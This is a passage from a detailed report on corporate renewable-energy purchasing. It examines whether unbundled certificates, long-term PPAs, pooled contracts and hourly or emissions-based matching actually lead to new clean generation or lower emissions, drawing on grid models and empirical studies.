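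Applying O'Shaughnessy's elasticity to European prices gives little more than this. At €1 per certificate, our company's 100 GWh purchase would lead to about 4 or 5 GWh of generation. At €0.20, it would lead to about 1 GWh.

Even those figures assume that the money goes to plants like the ones developers might build next. Langer and Brander (2024) found that 90 percent of the certificates used in Germany in 2017 came from hydropower, 47 percent from Norway, and 83 percent from plants more than 20 years old. The data are old, and wind and solar have since gained ground, but they show that buyers were mostly paying old plants. Almost all the certificates cost less than €3, while wholesale power in Germany was worth around €70 in 2024. Langer and Brander describe the income as a windfall for existing plants, and argue that it is increasingly a windfall for new ones too, because wind and solar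 have become cheaper than gas and would often be built without it.

Some certificate money goes to a government rather than a power company. France auctions the certificates from its subsidised plants, and the state is the only seller, according to EEX's *French auctions for Guarantees of Origin*. A company that buys wind certificates at these auctions is paying a government that had already agreed to support the wind farm. This may relieve taxpayers slightly, but it gives the farm's owner no extra reason to build another.

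Energy-system models can compare a grid that has a certificate market with the same grid without one. *Does the purchase of voluntary renewable energy certificates lead to emission reductions?* (Langer, Brander, Lloyd and colleagues, 2024) reviewed eight such studies from Europe and the United States. With recent government policies in place, annual matching did not significantly reduce emissions in the models. Buyers chose the cheapest new wind or solar projects, which replaced projects that developers would have built anyway. The models counted only newly built plants, which made certificates more likely to reduce emissions than they are in the actual market.

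O'Shaughnessy thinks these models exaggerate how much developers would build without voluntary buyers, noting that less than 10 percent of new off-site American capacity in 2023 opened without a long-term contract. This criticism is fair, but it is an argument for long-term contracts, and most unbundled certificates don't come with one.

### What the studies of corporate emissions measure

A 2022 study in *Nature Climate Change* by Anders Bjørn, Matthew Brander and two colleagues examined 115 companies that had reported a combined 31 percent fall in emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019. Excluding certificates, the fall was about 10 percent, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Firms inflate green energy claims*. The researchers projected that if the companies kept buying certificates at the same pace, they could report cuts of 7.2 percent a year while their real emissions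 fell by 3.6 percent.

Grist's *Companies are reporting cleaner electricity. Researchers say it’s a mirage* reported that the share of the companies' purchased energy covered by certificates rose from 8 percent to 27 percent over the period. The clothing retailer H&M's electricity, for example, became 66 percent cleaner by its own figures, almost entirely because of certificates. Based on the grids where it operated, its emissions from electricity rose by nearly 30 percent.

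This study assumed that certificates don't work, though people often cite it as proof that they don't. The researchers removed the certificates from the companies' accounts and recalculated. "We assumed that they had zero impact", Bjørn told Grist, adding that any effect in particular cases would be very small in the big picture. The 10 percent fall depends on that assumption. If each certificate had achieved 28 percent of what companies claimed for it, the top of the corrected American range, the true fall would have been around 16 percent. That is still only about half of the 31 percent claimed, so the main finding holds even with a fairly generous allowance for error.

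The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate goals, had certified the targets of all 115 companies in the sample, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. Companies without certified targets may rely on certificates more or less than these did.

A later study, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025), removed only the certificates that would fail three proposed rules covering the plant's age, its distance from the buyer, and whether the buyer had a PPA. The 206 companies in the sample had more than doubled their certificate purchases between their base year, usually 2019, and 2022. Applying all three rules lowered their combined reported emissions reduction from 21 percent to 17 percent but raised the share of companies behind on their targets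 from 28 percent to 50 percent.

A four-point change in the total could have this effect because it was spread unevenly across companies, and many of them must have been only just on track. A small group did better under the stricter rules because they had replaced weak certificates with stronger ones over time. Like its predecessor, the study shows how much companies' claims depend on particular certificates. It does not measure whether the certificates that pass all three tests lead to new plants.

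### The case for buying them anyway

The most promising argument for unbundled certificates is that their prices can rise a long way when supply is tight. In 2022 a drought cut the supply of European hydropower certificates by 55 TWh. Prices reached €10 that December, in the middle of an energy crisis, but buyers barely cut back. They used 36 TWh of certificates in November, the highest figure for that month in the European Commission study. With demand elasticity this low, the formula implies that almost all of a new buyer's demand has to come from extra supply. If certificates stayed at €10, they would provide about 15 percent of our European wind farm's income, enough to influence some investment decisions.

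The certificate price had fallen to about €0.40 by the end of 2024. A wind farm takes years to plan and decades to pay off, so developers treated the spike as a welcome bonus, and the volatility seems to have reduced confidence in the market.

British certificates went even higher, reaching €24.40 in October 2023, but this was because the government had stopped recognising European certificates that April, which cut companies off from the continental surplus.

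Corporate buyers alone would struggle to create a lasting shortage. The European Commission study estimates that demand would have to grow by more than 100 TWh every year until 2030 to use up the surplus, and it grew by about 50 TWh in 2025. RE100 members' unbundled purchases total 108 TWh worldwide, so they would need to add nearly that much again each year in Europe alone. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, expects European prices to remain moderate through the 2030s and 2040s if corporate demand stays near its current level.

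A group of buyers can have more influence if it refuses most of what is on offer. After a public debate in the Netherlands about imported green certificates, many Dutch customers, including the state-controlled railway, insisted on certificates from Dutch wind farms. At times they paid up to €8 per certificate when the European average was below €1. RE100's 15-year age limit could work the same way by ruling out most old dams.

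So far there is little sign in prices of a premium for newer plants. Montel's *Guarantees of Origin price outlook to 2060* lists a plant's age, technology and country among the things that earn a premium. But across Europe, prices for different technologies have stayed within about €0.15 of each other. In the French state's auction in February 2025, wind certificates sold for €0.49 and hydropower for €0.48. EEX reported wind a cent below hydropower in August, then at €0.81 against €0.71 for hydropower in December. Wind is an imperfect stand-in for newer plants, especially in an auction limited to subsidised ones, but a large premium for newer plants should still be visible in these prices.

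The volumes are a little more encouraging for the age limit. According to S&P Global, European use of solar certificates rose by 28 percent in 2025 and wind by 11 percent, compared with 6 percent for the market as a whole. Buyers do seem to be moving towards newer kinds of plant, but there are plenty of those. The yearly supply of wind certificates grew by 202 TWh between 2015 and 2023, and a 14-year-old wind farm meets RE100's age limit even though its owner built it long before the buyer bought certificates from it.

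Defenders of certificates also point out that small buyers have few alternatives. About 9.7 million American customers bought voluntary renewable power in 2023, but S&P's records list only about 230 voluntary buyers with long-term power contracts. A small firm that developers turn away may have to choose between certificates and nothing. But a lack of alternatives doesn't make certificates more effective, and most RE100 members aren't small.

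A company the size of our example could at least sign a multi-year contract for certificates from a planned wind farm. At $2 per certificate, a ten-year contract would cost $2 million. It would cover only about 7 percent of the farm's income, so it would rarely determine whether the farm is built, but a lender could take it into account, unlike a purchase the company might not repeat next year. The cheapest option may crowd out choices like this. The NewClimate Institute (2026) argues that companies with flexible accounting rules tend to choose cheap credits over actual emission cuts.

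Certificates are better at preventing double claims than at increasing electricity supply. Without them or a similar system, several customers could claim the same wind farm's electricity. European law gives guarantees of origin the "sole function" of showing customers where their energy came from. Bjørn, Gebara and Brander (2025) argue that double counting, additionality and deliverability are three distinct problems that need separate solutions. For example, a registry can perfectly track every certificate from a dam built in 1961 without adding any electricity to the grid.

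Two companies can take credit for the same hydropower even when certificates are tracked. A German company can buy Norwegian hydropower certificates and report zero emissions under the market-based method, while a factory in Norway uses the location-based method to report the low emissions of its local grid.

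## How long-term purchase contracts get power plants built, and when they do not

A long-term power purchase agreement (PPA) is much more likely than an unbundled certificate to get a power plant built, because it can fix the price of all the plant's output for ten years or more, and banks will lend against that income. But the contract doesn't necessarily have to come from a company with a renewable-energy pledge. Utilities also sign PPAs, and developers in the United States can often choose between customers. A corporate PPA therefore probably causes more new generation than unbundled certificates for the same amount of power, but less than the full output the buyer claims.

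### Why lenders want a steady price

A wind or solar farm costs a lot to build and little to run. Its owner usually borrows part of the money and owes similar repayments every year, even though the price of electricity can vary widely. In PJM, the power market that stretches from Illinois to the mid-Atlantic coast, the average value of renewable output ranged from $30 to over $70 per megawatt-hour within two years, according to CEBA's *Corporate Demand Drives Clean Energy* (2025).

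Lenders judge whether a project can cope with such swings by its debt service coverage ratio:

**Coverage ratio = (revenue − running costs) / loan payments**

If the ratio is below 1, the farm can't pay its lenders out of its income. Lenders ask for an expected ratio of between 1.25 and 1.8, depending partly on whether the project has a contract. A farm that needs a ratio of 1.25 can borrow 44 percent more than one with the same expected income that needs 1.8. Investors have to supply the rest of the money, and they expect a higher return than lenders do. *Corporate Power Purchase Agreements and Renewable Energy Growth* (Backstrom, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that financing makes up 12 to 37 percent of the cost of German solar projects, and as much as half in developing countries.

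A virtual PPA steadies the farm's revenue through its cash settlement:

**Payment from buyer to developer = (agreed price − market price) × output**

A negative result means that the developer pays the buyer.

Suppose a 100-megawatt wind farm generates 350,400 MWh a year and has a virtual PPA for all of it at $50 per MWh. Each year it spends $2.8 million on running costs and owes its lenders $9.8 million. The two market prices below match the recent range in PJM.

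| | Low-price year | High-price year |
|---|---|---|
| Market price per MWh | $30 | $70 |
| Farm's sales on the market | $10.5 million | $24.5 million |
| Payment from buyer | $7.0 million | −$7.0 million |
| Farm's total revenue | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| Left after running costs and loan payments | $4.9 million | $4.9 million |
| Left if the farm had no contract | −$2.1 million | $11.9 million |

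With the contract, the farm has a coverage ratio of 1.5 in both years. Without it, the ratio would fall to 0.8 in the low-price year. The farm would make large profits in the high-price year, but they would do little to offset the bank's risk, because loan repayments don't rise with the farm's profits.

The payments between the buyer and the developer cancel out over the two years, so the buyer has given the developer certainty without any net subsidy. The buyer may also gain some certainty if its own electricity bill follows the same market, since the bill is then low in the year it pays the developer and high in the year the developer pays it. A company whose factories are in another region gets less protection, because prices there may move differently.

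A virtual PPA still leaves the developer with some risks. It fixes the price but not the amount of wind. Many contracts also calculate the buyer's payment from the price at a regional trading hub, while the farm sells at the price where it connects to the grid. If the hub price is $30 but congestion has pushed the farm's local price down to $20, the farm receives $20 from the market and $20 from the buyer, or $40 in total. If that gap lasted a year, the farm would lose $3.5 million of its $4.9 million margin. Kobus and colleagues found signs that buyers were pushing more of this risk onto developers. Market participants also told them that the average contract had shortened from 15–20 years to about 10, which leaves the later years of a 20-year loan uncovered.

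### How much a contract reduces the risk of missed payments

CEBA commissioned REsurety, a renewable-energy data company, to measure this protection. CEBA represents many of the companies that sign PPAs, and it published the results partly to answer studies that questioned whether corporate buying matters.

REsurety simulated the finances of 251 wind and solar projects in PJM, in ERCOT (most of Texas) and in MISO (much of the Midwest and part of the South). It used output and prices from 2015 to 2024, and assumed each project had a loan with payments that its average income would cover about 1.5 times. It counted a project as distressed if its income fell short of its loan payments over any two-year period.

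Among projects that sold only at market prices, 38 percent in ERCOT and over 70 percent in MISO and PJM became distressed. With a virtual PPA, the share fell to 9 percent in ERCOT and to 4 percent or less in MISO and PJM. In its announcement, CEBA described these as reductions of 80 percent in ERCOT and 90 percent in MISO and PJM. It put the reduction from certificates at 30 percent, but their effect varied widely by market, at 52 percent in ERCOT, 23 percent in MISO, and 17 percent in PJM.

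Much of the virtual PPA's advantage comes from how REsurety set up the test. A fixed price removes price risk by definition. REsurety also chose each contract's price so that payments between buyer and developer would add up to zero over the contract's life, which nobody can do in advance. And it left out projects whose local price had differed from the hub price by more than $10 on average over any two years, the projects an ordinary virtual PPA protects least.

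The distress rates for projects without contracts are probably too high, because REsurety assumed their loans were as large as those of projects with contracts. A bank would lend them less, so they would miss fewer payments, although their owners would have to raise more money from investors. The simulation shows why a lender wants a project to have a contract, but it can't show how many projects would have gone unbuilt without one, because all 251 projects in it exist.

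The certificate result also depends on REsurety's generous assumption that each project would sell certificates for all its output at $2.74 every year. Voluntary buyers rarely commit for more than a few years.

A utility's contract at the same price would have protected the projects equally well. CEBA says corporate deals "represent" 41 percent of the clean capacity added to the American grid between 2014 and 2024, but this figure compares the capacity in signed deals with the capacity that developers built. Some signed projects had yet to open, and others might likewise have opened with a different customer.

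### What happened in American counties

Backstrom and colleagues looked for the effect of PPAs in records of what developers built. Two of the researchers, Michael Gillenwater and Matthew Brander, had earlier found that voluntary certificates had little or no effect. The software company Salesforce funded the work through an unrestricted grant to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, where Gillenwater works.

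They combined the generating capacity of 2,313 American counties from 1990 to 2021 with data on about 5,000 wind and solar projects that had PPAs. Their method, a two-way fixed effects regression, can be written like this:

**Renewable capacity = b × PPA capacity + controls + county effect + year effect + error**

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as how windy they are. The year effect removes changes that affect every county at once, such as a new federal tax credit. The controls include income, population density, natural gas prices and the strictness of state renewable quotas. After these adjustments, b is the number of extra megawatts of renewable capacity associated with one megawatt of PPA capacity.

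For all PPAs together, b was 1.50. The next table splits this result by type of buyer. "Non-utility" covers companies, universities and public bodies. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Capacity measured | Non-utility PPAs | Utility PPAs |
|---|---|---|
| All renewables | 1.57 (1.01 to 2.13) | 1.39 (0.91 to 1.88) |
| Solar | 1.58 (1.33 to 1.84) | 2.29 (1.23 to 3.34) |
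| Wind | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.27) | 0.92 (0.74 to 1.10) |

According to the paper's abstract, non-utility PPAs generally have a smaller effect than utility PPAs. The solar estimates fit that claim, but in the estimates for wind and for all renewables, non-utility PPAs have the larger effect. The ranges overlap too much to tell which kind of buyer has more effect.

If a 100-megawatt wind farm with a PPA opens in a county, the county's renewable capacity rises by 100 megawatts, even if the developer would have built the farm anyway. Backstrom and colleagues therefore treat a value of 1, meaning one added megawatt per contracted megawatt, as "mechanical" and take only values clearly above 1 as a sign of additionality. Only solar PPAs meet that test. The researchers suggest that state quotas were the main reason for wind development.

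A value above 1 means that counties with PPA projects also gained other renewable capacity. The contracts may have helped, for example by encouraging new power lines or giving local developers experience. But falling panel prices could also have attracted developers to sunny counties, with or without a PPA. The county effect doesn't control for this, because the advantage of being sunny grew over the period. Consistent with this explanation, the extra solar capacity was concentrated in the sunnier half of counties. For utility PPAs, b was 2.33 there and 0.53 in the other half.

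The comparison between counties also misses displacement. If a corporate contract leads a developer to build in one Texas county instead of another, the regression records a gain although the national total hasn't changed.

The benchmark of 1 may have a further problem. The paper describes PPA capacity as the amount newly opened in each year, but compares it with a county's total capacity, which builds up over many years. If the regression used the figures in this form, a PPA with no wider effect would not necessarily produce a value of exactly 1.

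Backstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe projects that failed to find funding, and they warn against using their results to claim that any individual project is additional. Their study weakens the argument that corporate PPAs are irrelevant, because these contracts clearly accompany growth in renewables, especially solar. But it doesn't provide a multiplier that a company could apply to its contracts to calculate how much generation it caused.

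### Why a signed contract may add nothing

A developer that loses one customer can often find another. In S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026), Caileen Gamache, a lawyer who negotiates PPAs, described the American market as largely a "sellers' market" because of demand from data centres. If Google turns down a Texas solar farm, Meta may sign instead and the farm would still open.

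Prices roughly indicate which projects need a buyer with environmental motives. *Voluntary Renewable Programs* (2026), a paper on green electricity pricing, notes that PPA prices are often close to wholesale prices, so the extra cost of buying green power is small or even negative. According to Kobus and colleagues, Texas wind farms in late 2020 offered contracts at about $17 per megawatt-hour, below expected market prices in most of the state. Any company that wanted cheap power had a reason to sign. Wind contracts in PJM cost about $36, more than the market price even at peak times, so a buyer there was more likely to be paying for something an ordinary customer wouldn't.

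Defenders of PPAs can reply that buyers matter together even if no single buyer is indispensable. If Google takes the Texas solar farm, Meta has to look for another one, and the competition raises contract prices until more projects become worth building. As in the certificate market, the share of purchased power that is additional depends on how strongly developers and other buyers respond to the higher price. The number of companies signing American deals fell by about half in 2025 while the volume rose, which suggests that large buyers may have displaced some smaller ones, although policy uncertainty also deterred companies.

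Government support can make a corporate contract redundant as well. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) attributes the record additions expected in the United States to both tax credits and data-centre demand, and it is hard to say how much either would have added alone. State quotas raise a similar problem, because a utility that must buy renewable power would have signed a contract with some developer anyway.

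*Consequential Impacts of Voluntary Clean Energy Procurement* (2024), a study by the energy consultancy E3, examined this problem with a model of California's grid. Meta paid for part of the study and reviewed it before publication. In scenarios where strict climate policy made clean power scarce, corporate purchases led to enough new generation to match the buyers' demand. In most scenarios with a surplus of certificates, they led to less new generation than the buyers' demand, because the buyers could buy from plants that developers would have built anyway.

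E3 nevertheless concluded that the vast majority of clean projects will still need long-term contracts. The two findings are compatible because models of this kind typically assume that developers can finance any project that is profitable on average, which ignores lenders' worry about a few bad years. In practice somebody has to remove that worry, but it could be a utility, a government or a different company. Subsidies don't always reassure lenders, because a project can be profitable on average and still miss its loan payments when prices fall. CEBA expects the cost of power from projects that lose their federal tax credits to rise by more than 30 percent, so contracts may determine whether more projects get built as the credits disappear.

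Grid connections can limit what any buyer achieves. If a region can connect only ten new plants this year and twenty are ready, a contract may help one developer get ahead of another without changing how many plants are connected. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that grid constraints are delaying new connections in the United States and Europe, though it is mainly about data centres seeking power. A contract can still help if it gives a developer the money to pay for grid upgrades, or if some projects ahead in the queue lack financing and will eventually drop out.

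Even a plant that would not have been built without a contract can reduce what others build. Wind farms in the same region tend to generate at the same times, so each new one lowers the price the others receive in windy hours. An uncontracted project that was barely profitable at $45 per megawatt-hour may not go ahead at $44. E3 cites this loss of revenue as a reason later projects will need contracts too. The new plant's net contribution is then smaller than its output, though usually not zero, because lower prices also make coal and gas plants less profitable.

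The buyer shares this risk. If the market price in the example above stayed at $30 for ten years, the company would pay the developer $70 million. European companies have become warier for this reason. The law firm Bird & Bird's guide *Corporate PPAs* (2025) reports that German companies contracted for only 228 megawatts in the first half of 2025, down from 1,200 a year earlier, as a surplus of solar power caused more hours of negative prices. A buyer willing to sign in such a market is more likely to make the difference in whether a plant gets built, because the developer has fewer alternatives. But another solar farm is also less useful there, since much of its power arrives when the grid already has too much.

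A contract can also have a partial effect by bringing a project forward. If a 15-year PPA lets the developer of the example wind farm build it three years sooner, three years of output are additional, which is about 1 million MWh, or 20 percent of what the contract covers. A company that claims credit for all the contracted output would overstate its effect fivefold, although the contract would still have been useful.

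Nobody can directly check whether a particular plant would have been built without a given buyer, so the best a buyer can do is choose projects that are unlikely to find another one. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) ranks the purchasing options using an economic model in which developers build only if they expect to cover their financing costs. In the model, unbundled certificates led to essentially no new renewable plants. Plants with storage on the customer's own site led to the most, because the customer took on all of the developer's revenue risk. PPAs reduce that risk but do not eliminate it.

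### How much companies buy, and which companies

Companies announced contracts for 55.9 gigawatts of clean power worldwide in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Corporate Clean Energy Buying Fell in 2025* (2026). That was 10 percent less than the 2024 record and the first fall in nearly a decade. Volumes fell by 13 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, to 17 gigawatts, and by about a third in Asia-Pacific, to 6.9 gigawatts. The United States reached a record 29.5 gigawatts, but only 33 companies signed deals there, 51 percent fewer than the year before.

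CEBA's own count for the United States is similar. It recorded 27.3 gigawatts in 2025, up 12 percent, while the number of participants fell 40 percent, according to PV Tech's *US companies bought record amount of clean energy in 2025* (2026). Companies then announced over 13 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026, nearly half the previous year's total, according to a CEBA statement in Columbia Gorge News.

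Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft accounted for 49 percent of BloombergNEF's worldwide total for 2025. S&P Global, which uses a narrower count of renewable contracts, attributes 16.8 of 20.4 gigawatts to them, or 82 percent. In S&P Global's figures for PPAs, their share rose from 76 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 90 percent in early 2026. By February 2026 the four had contracted for about 135 gigawatts worldwide, according to S&P Global.

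These totals overstate how much new capacity companies are paying for. In June 2025, for example, Meta signed a contract for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, which has been running since the 1980s. Such a contract may keep an old reactor open without getting a new one built. Meta's agreements in January 2026 covered up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power, some from existing plants and some from reactors proposed by Oklo and TerraPower. The contracts for new reactors are more likely to add capacity that would not otherwise be built, because few other customers would commit to an unproven design.

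The largest buyers' electricity use is also growing quickly. S&P Global estimates that data centres used about 270 TWh in 2025 and obtained about 180 TWh of clean power through PPAs. A new solar farm that serves a new data centre can be fully additional without lowering the grid's emissions, because the data centre adds demand. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, agreed with CEBA that corporate contracts play a key role, but told Utility Dive that utilities were proposing gas plants and delaying coal closures to serve these customers.

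### Sharing a project among smaller buyers

Most companies can't sign a PPA alone. To estimate the potential American market, Kobus and colleagues started with commercial demand in places where the rules and prices suited PPAs. They removed 52 percent of it because the companies were too small, then 38 percent of the remainder because the companies lacked an investment-grade credit rating, which indicates a low risk of default. That left 30 percent of the original demand.

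The buyer's credit matters because an unsubsidised project may get almost all its revenue from one contract. A buyer is also most likely to want to leave the contract when market prices fall, which is when the developer most needs it. If the market price falls to $30, a struggling company with a $50 contract could save a lot of money by defaulting. Bird & Bird says lenders may therefore ask for extra security, such as a guarantee from the buyer's parent company.

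A pooled contract spreads this risk. Suppose ten equal buyers share the example wind farm, each responsible only for its own tenth. If one fails in the low-price year, the farm loses $0.7 million instead of $7 million. It could lose six buyers and still pay its lenders. This example overstates the protection somewhat, since a recession could bankrupt several buyers and lower electricity prices at the same time. Lenders would be safer if the members guaranteed each other's payments, but few companies would want to take on an unrelated company's debts.

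A strong member can make a pool much easier to finance. In an early American example, announced in October 2016, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) joined with Boston Medical Center and Post Office Square Redevelopment Corporation, which runs a park and garage in Boston. The three agreed to buy the output of a new 60-megawatt solar farm in North Carolina for 25 years. MIT took 73 percent, the hospital 26 percent and Post Office Square 1 percent, so the developer's income depended mostly on MIT, which has a top credit rating. MIT could probably have signed a large contract alone, but a developer would have been unlikely to negotiate a separate 25-year deal for Post Office Square's 0.6 megawatts.

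The City of Melbourne led a group of 14 organisations, including universities, banks and local councils. In 2017 they agreed to buy 88 GWh a year from a wind farm that the developer Pacific Hydro was planning at Crowlands in Victoria, Australia. Pacific Hydro built the 80-megawatt farm, which was operating by 2019. The group bought roughly a third of what a farm of that size would normally generate, so the developer still carried the risk of selling the rest.

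Public guarantees could make small buyers less dependent on a strong partner. In early 2025 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced a pilot scheme with an indicative budget of €500 million. *Beyond the Fixed Price* (2026) explains that a commercial bank or similar institution guarantees a company's payments to the developer, and the European Investment Bank takes on part of the risk that the company won't pay. According to *Renewing Reliability* (2026), the scheme is for medium-sized and larger companies, so it may not reach the smallest ones. A guarantee also doesn't make the contract simpler, and Bird & Bird reports that negotiating a PPA can still take 12 to 24 months.

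## Matching by hour and place, and the dispute over accounting rules

A long-term contract can get a solar farm built, but the buyer may still use gas-fired power every night. Most corporate targets don't account for this because they use annual matching, which compares only yearly totals of clean power bought and electricity used. Models of the American and European grids suggest that companies would cut emissions more reliably through hourly matching, in which clean power from the same region covers their consumption in each hour, though this would usually cost them more. The largest buyers disagree about whether accounting rules should require hourly matching, and the body that writes those rules has not yet decided.

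### How solar power can cover 100 percent of a company's use

A hypothetical company uses 100 MWh of electricity each day and 100 MWh each night. It buys 200 MWh a day from a new solar farm on its own grid. After dark, its power comes from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh.

| MWh | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's consumption | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Solar power it buys | 200 | 0 | 200 |
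| Solar power generated while the company needs it | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Surplus solar power for other customers | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gas power the company uses | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The company is 100 percent renewable with annual matching, and reports no emissions under the market-based method, but is only 50 percent renewable with hourly matching. Gas plants emit 40 tonnes a night to serve it in both cases.

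The annual claim could still be fair. If the surplus solar power cuts daytime gas generation elsewhere on the grid by 100 MWh, it saves 40 tonnes, which offsets the night's emissions. If it only replaces a solar farm that a developer would otherwise have built, it saves nothing. Working out which happens requires a model of the whole grid.

### What the grid models found

Researchers at Princeton University and the Technical University of Berlin have built models that calculate the cheapest mix of power plants, storage and transmission lines to meet demand throughout a year. To find how companies' purchases affect emissions, they run the models with and without those purchases and compare the results. *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (Xu, Ricks and colleagues) covers the western United States, and *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts...*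 (Riepin and Brown, 2023) covers Europe.

The emissions figures for Germany in the table come from dividing the national reductions that Riepin and Brown report by the participating companies' consumption.

| | Xu and colleagues | Riepin and Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Where the buyers are | California; Wyoming and Colorado | Ireland, western Denmark, Germany, Poland |
| Year | 2030 | 2025 and 2030 |
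| Share of commercial and industrial demand taking part | 10% or 25% in the main cases | 10% |
| Plants that count | New, in the buyer's region | New, in the buyer's region |
| Government policy | Federal tax credits and state quotas | National renewable targets |
| Emissions cut by annual matching, per MWh of buyers' demand | About zero | 0.33 tonnes (Germany, 2025) |
| Emissions cut by 100% hourly matching, per MWh of buyers' demand | Over 0.25 tonnes in California, at least 0.2 in Wyoming and Colorado | 0.42 tonnes (Germany, 2025) |

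Both models favour hourly matching, but they disagree about whether annual matching does any good.

Hourly matching gets expensive as the matched share nears 100 percent. In California, where wholesale power costs about $34 per megawatt-hour in the model, matching 84 percent of consumption by the hour adds $8. Matching all of it adds as much as $27 if companies can use only established technologies such as wind, solar and batteries. In windy Wyoming and Colorado, the extra cost rises from about $1 to between $6 and $15.

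The pattern in Ireland is similar. For a constant demand of 220 megawatts, annual matching requires 1.3 gigawatts of wind and solar, while full hourly matching requires up to 4 gigawatts, plus batteries. Reaching 90 or 95 percent hourly matching costs only slightly more than annual matching. Reaching 98 percent costs 54 percent more, and the last two percentage points more than double the cost. With long-duration storage and power plants that can run in any weather, full hourly matching costs only 15 percent more than annual matching, but some of those technologies are still prototypes.

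These estimates are probably too low for a company acting alone. The models treat all participating companies as one customer, so one company's surplus can cover another's shortage, and they assume perfect knowledge of the coming year's weather and demand.

### Why annual matching can replace other projects

Suppose midday electricity prices in a region can support ten new solar farms, but an eleventh would push prices so low that it lost money. If companies sign contracts for three farms, other developers can profitably build only seven more, so the region still ends up with ten.

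This is roughly what happened in the Princeton model. Companies that matched annually bought the cheapest clean power available, which was solar in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. Other developers then built fewer of the same kinds of plants, and fossil plants ran about as much as before. In most cases the companies paid no premium, because the plants they chose were profitable without their purchases.

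A company that matches by the hour also has to buy clean power for still winter evenings. It therefore pays for batteries, geothermal plants or other equipment that developers would not have built for the ordinary market, and gas and coal plants run less as a result. Riepin and Brown reran their model with sales of surplus clean power to other customers blocked, to separate the effect of those sales from the effect of better timing. Better timing accounted for a large share of the emissions reduction in every region.

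The near-zero result for annual matching depends on government policy. In the Princeton model, federal tax credits made so much wind and solar profitable that supply exceeded what state quotas required. At a webinar held by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid specialists, the researchers reported that state quotas called for renewable power equal to about 34 percent of western demand, while qualifying supply reached 43 percent (ESIG, *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, 2023).

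Xu and colleagues also tested a law requiring 80 percent clean electricity, when the market alone would have reached 74 percent. The clean power that companies bought came on top of the legal minimum, so annual matching did cut emissions. It was also the cheapest method, at $10 to $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with $20 to $100 for hourly matching.

This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two models. Riepin and Brown required every country to meet its national renewable target, and the companies' purchases seem to have been additional to those targets. They also measured emissions only in the buyers' own region, so the reductions they report may include some emissions that moved to neighbouring countries.

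The American result may be out of date too. The model assumed a tax credit of $26 per megawatt-hour for many projects, and those credits are now disappearing. With fewer projects profitable on their own, a company's annual purchases are more likely to support projects that would not otherwise be built. The model also leaves out lenders' reluctance to finance projects without contracts. "Nearly zero" is therefore too low an estimate for annual matching through long-term contracts, though it may be about right for a company that buys whatever is cheapest in a well-supplied market.

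Hourly matching also has a loophole if companies can sell unlimited surplus power. In Xu and colleagues' model of Wyoming and Colorado, companies allowed to do this contracted with wind farms that generated more than five times what they needed. Even on calm days, a small fraction of that output covered most of their consumption. They sold the rest, which displaced other wind farms, and the emissions benefit almost disappeared. An hourly rule therefore works better if companies can't claim a small share of a very large portfolio's output.

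The benefit also depends on how dirty the grid is. Full hourly matching cut emissions by 572 kilograms per megawatt-hour in Poland in 2025, but by less than 4 kilograms in Denmark in 2030, where little fossil generation was left to replace. *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies*, by the American electricity research institute EPRI, likewise found that the effect varied with policy, region and available technology.

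### The case for buying where power is dirtiest

Some companies would rather count tonnes than hours. Under a rule known as emissions matching or carbon matching, a company estimates the emissions its consumption causes, then buys clean power until it has avoided the same amount, wherever that is cheapest. The calculation uses marginal emissions rates:

**Marginal emissions rate = change in the grid's emissions / change in demand**

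**Company's footprint = marginal emissions rate × electricity used**

Suppose the marginal emissions rate for the company in the first table is 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour by day and 0.4 by night. Its consumption causes 60 tonnes of emissions a day, and its 200 MWh of solar power avoids only 40. To offset all 60 tonnes, it would need 300 MWh a day from the local solar farm, or 75 MWh from one in a coal-heavy region where each megawatt-hour avoids 0.8 tonnes.

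Avila, He and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization*. All six authors work for Meta. Their best example is a data centre that draws power from a clean generator and a fossil-fuel plant, but the line from the clean generator is full. Because of how power flows through the network, each extra megawatt used at the data centre requires two more from the fossil-fuel plant and one less from the clean generator. The marginal emissions rate is 1.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, three times the grid's average.

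If the data centre grows by 5 megawatts and its owner adds 5 megawatts of clean capacity behind the full line, emissions rise from 27 to 36 tonnes an hour. Annual matching would not show this increase, and hourly matching might not either if the rules treated the whole area as one region. Marginal rates would also show the value of upgrading the line.

But Avila and colleagues calculate these rates for individual moments, with a fixed set of power plants and lines. That works for deciding when to charge a battery. A 15-year contract for a new solar farm affects what other developers build, and their calculation leaves that out.

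Gas plants were often the ones that adjusted to small changes in demand, so a new solar farm appeared to avoid gas emissions. Over several years, however, it mostly replaced other solar farms. When Xu and colleagues accounted for this, emissions matching did no better than annual matching.

Marginal rates can also shift a great deal of responsibility for emissions at once. In another of Avila and colleagues' examples, an 80-megawatt customer runs entirely on clean power until a 20-megawatt newcomer arrives and a gas plant must start. The existing customer's footprint rises from zero to 80 tonnes an hour, although the gas plant emits only 10. The totals balance because the clean generator is credited with 90 tonnes, but a company would struggle to plan around a footprint that other customers can change so suddenly.

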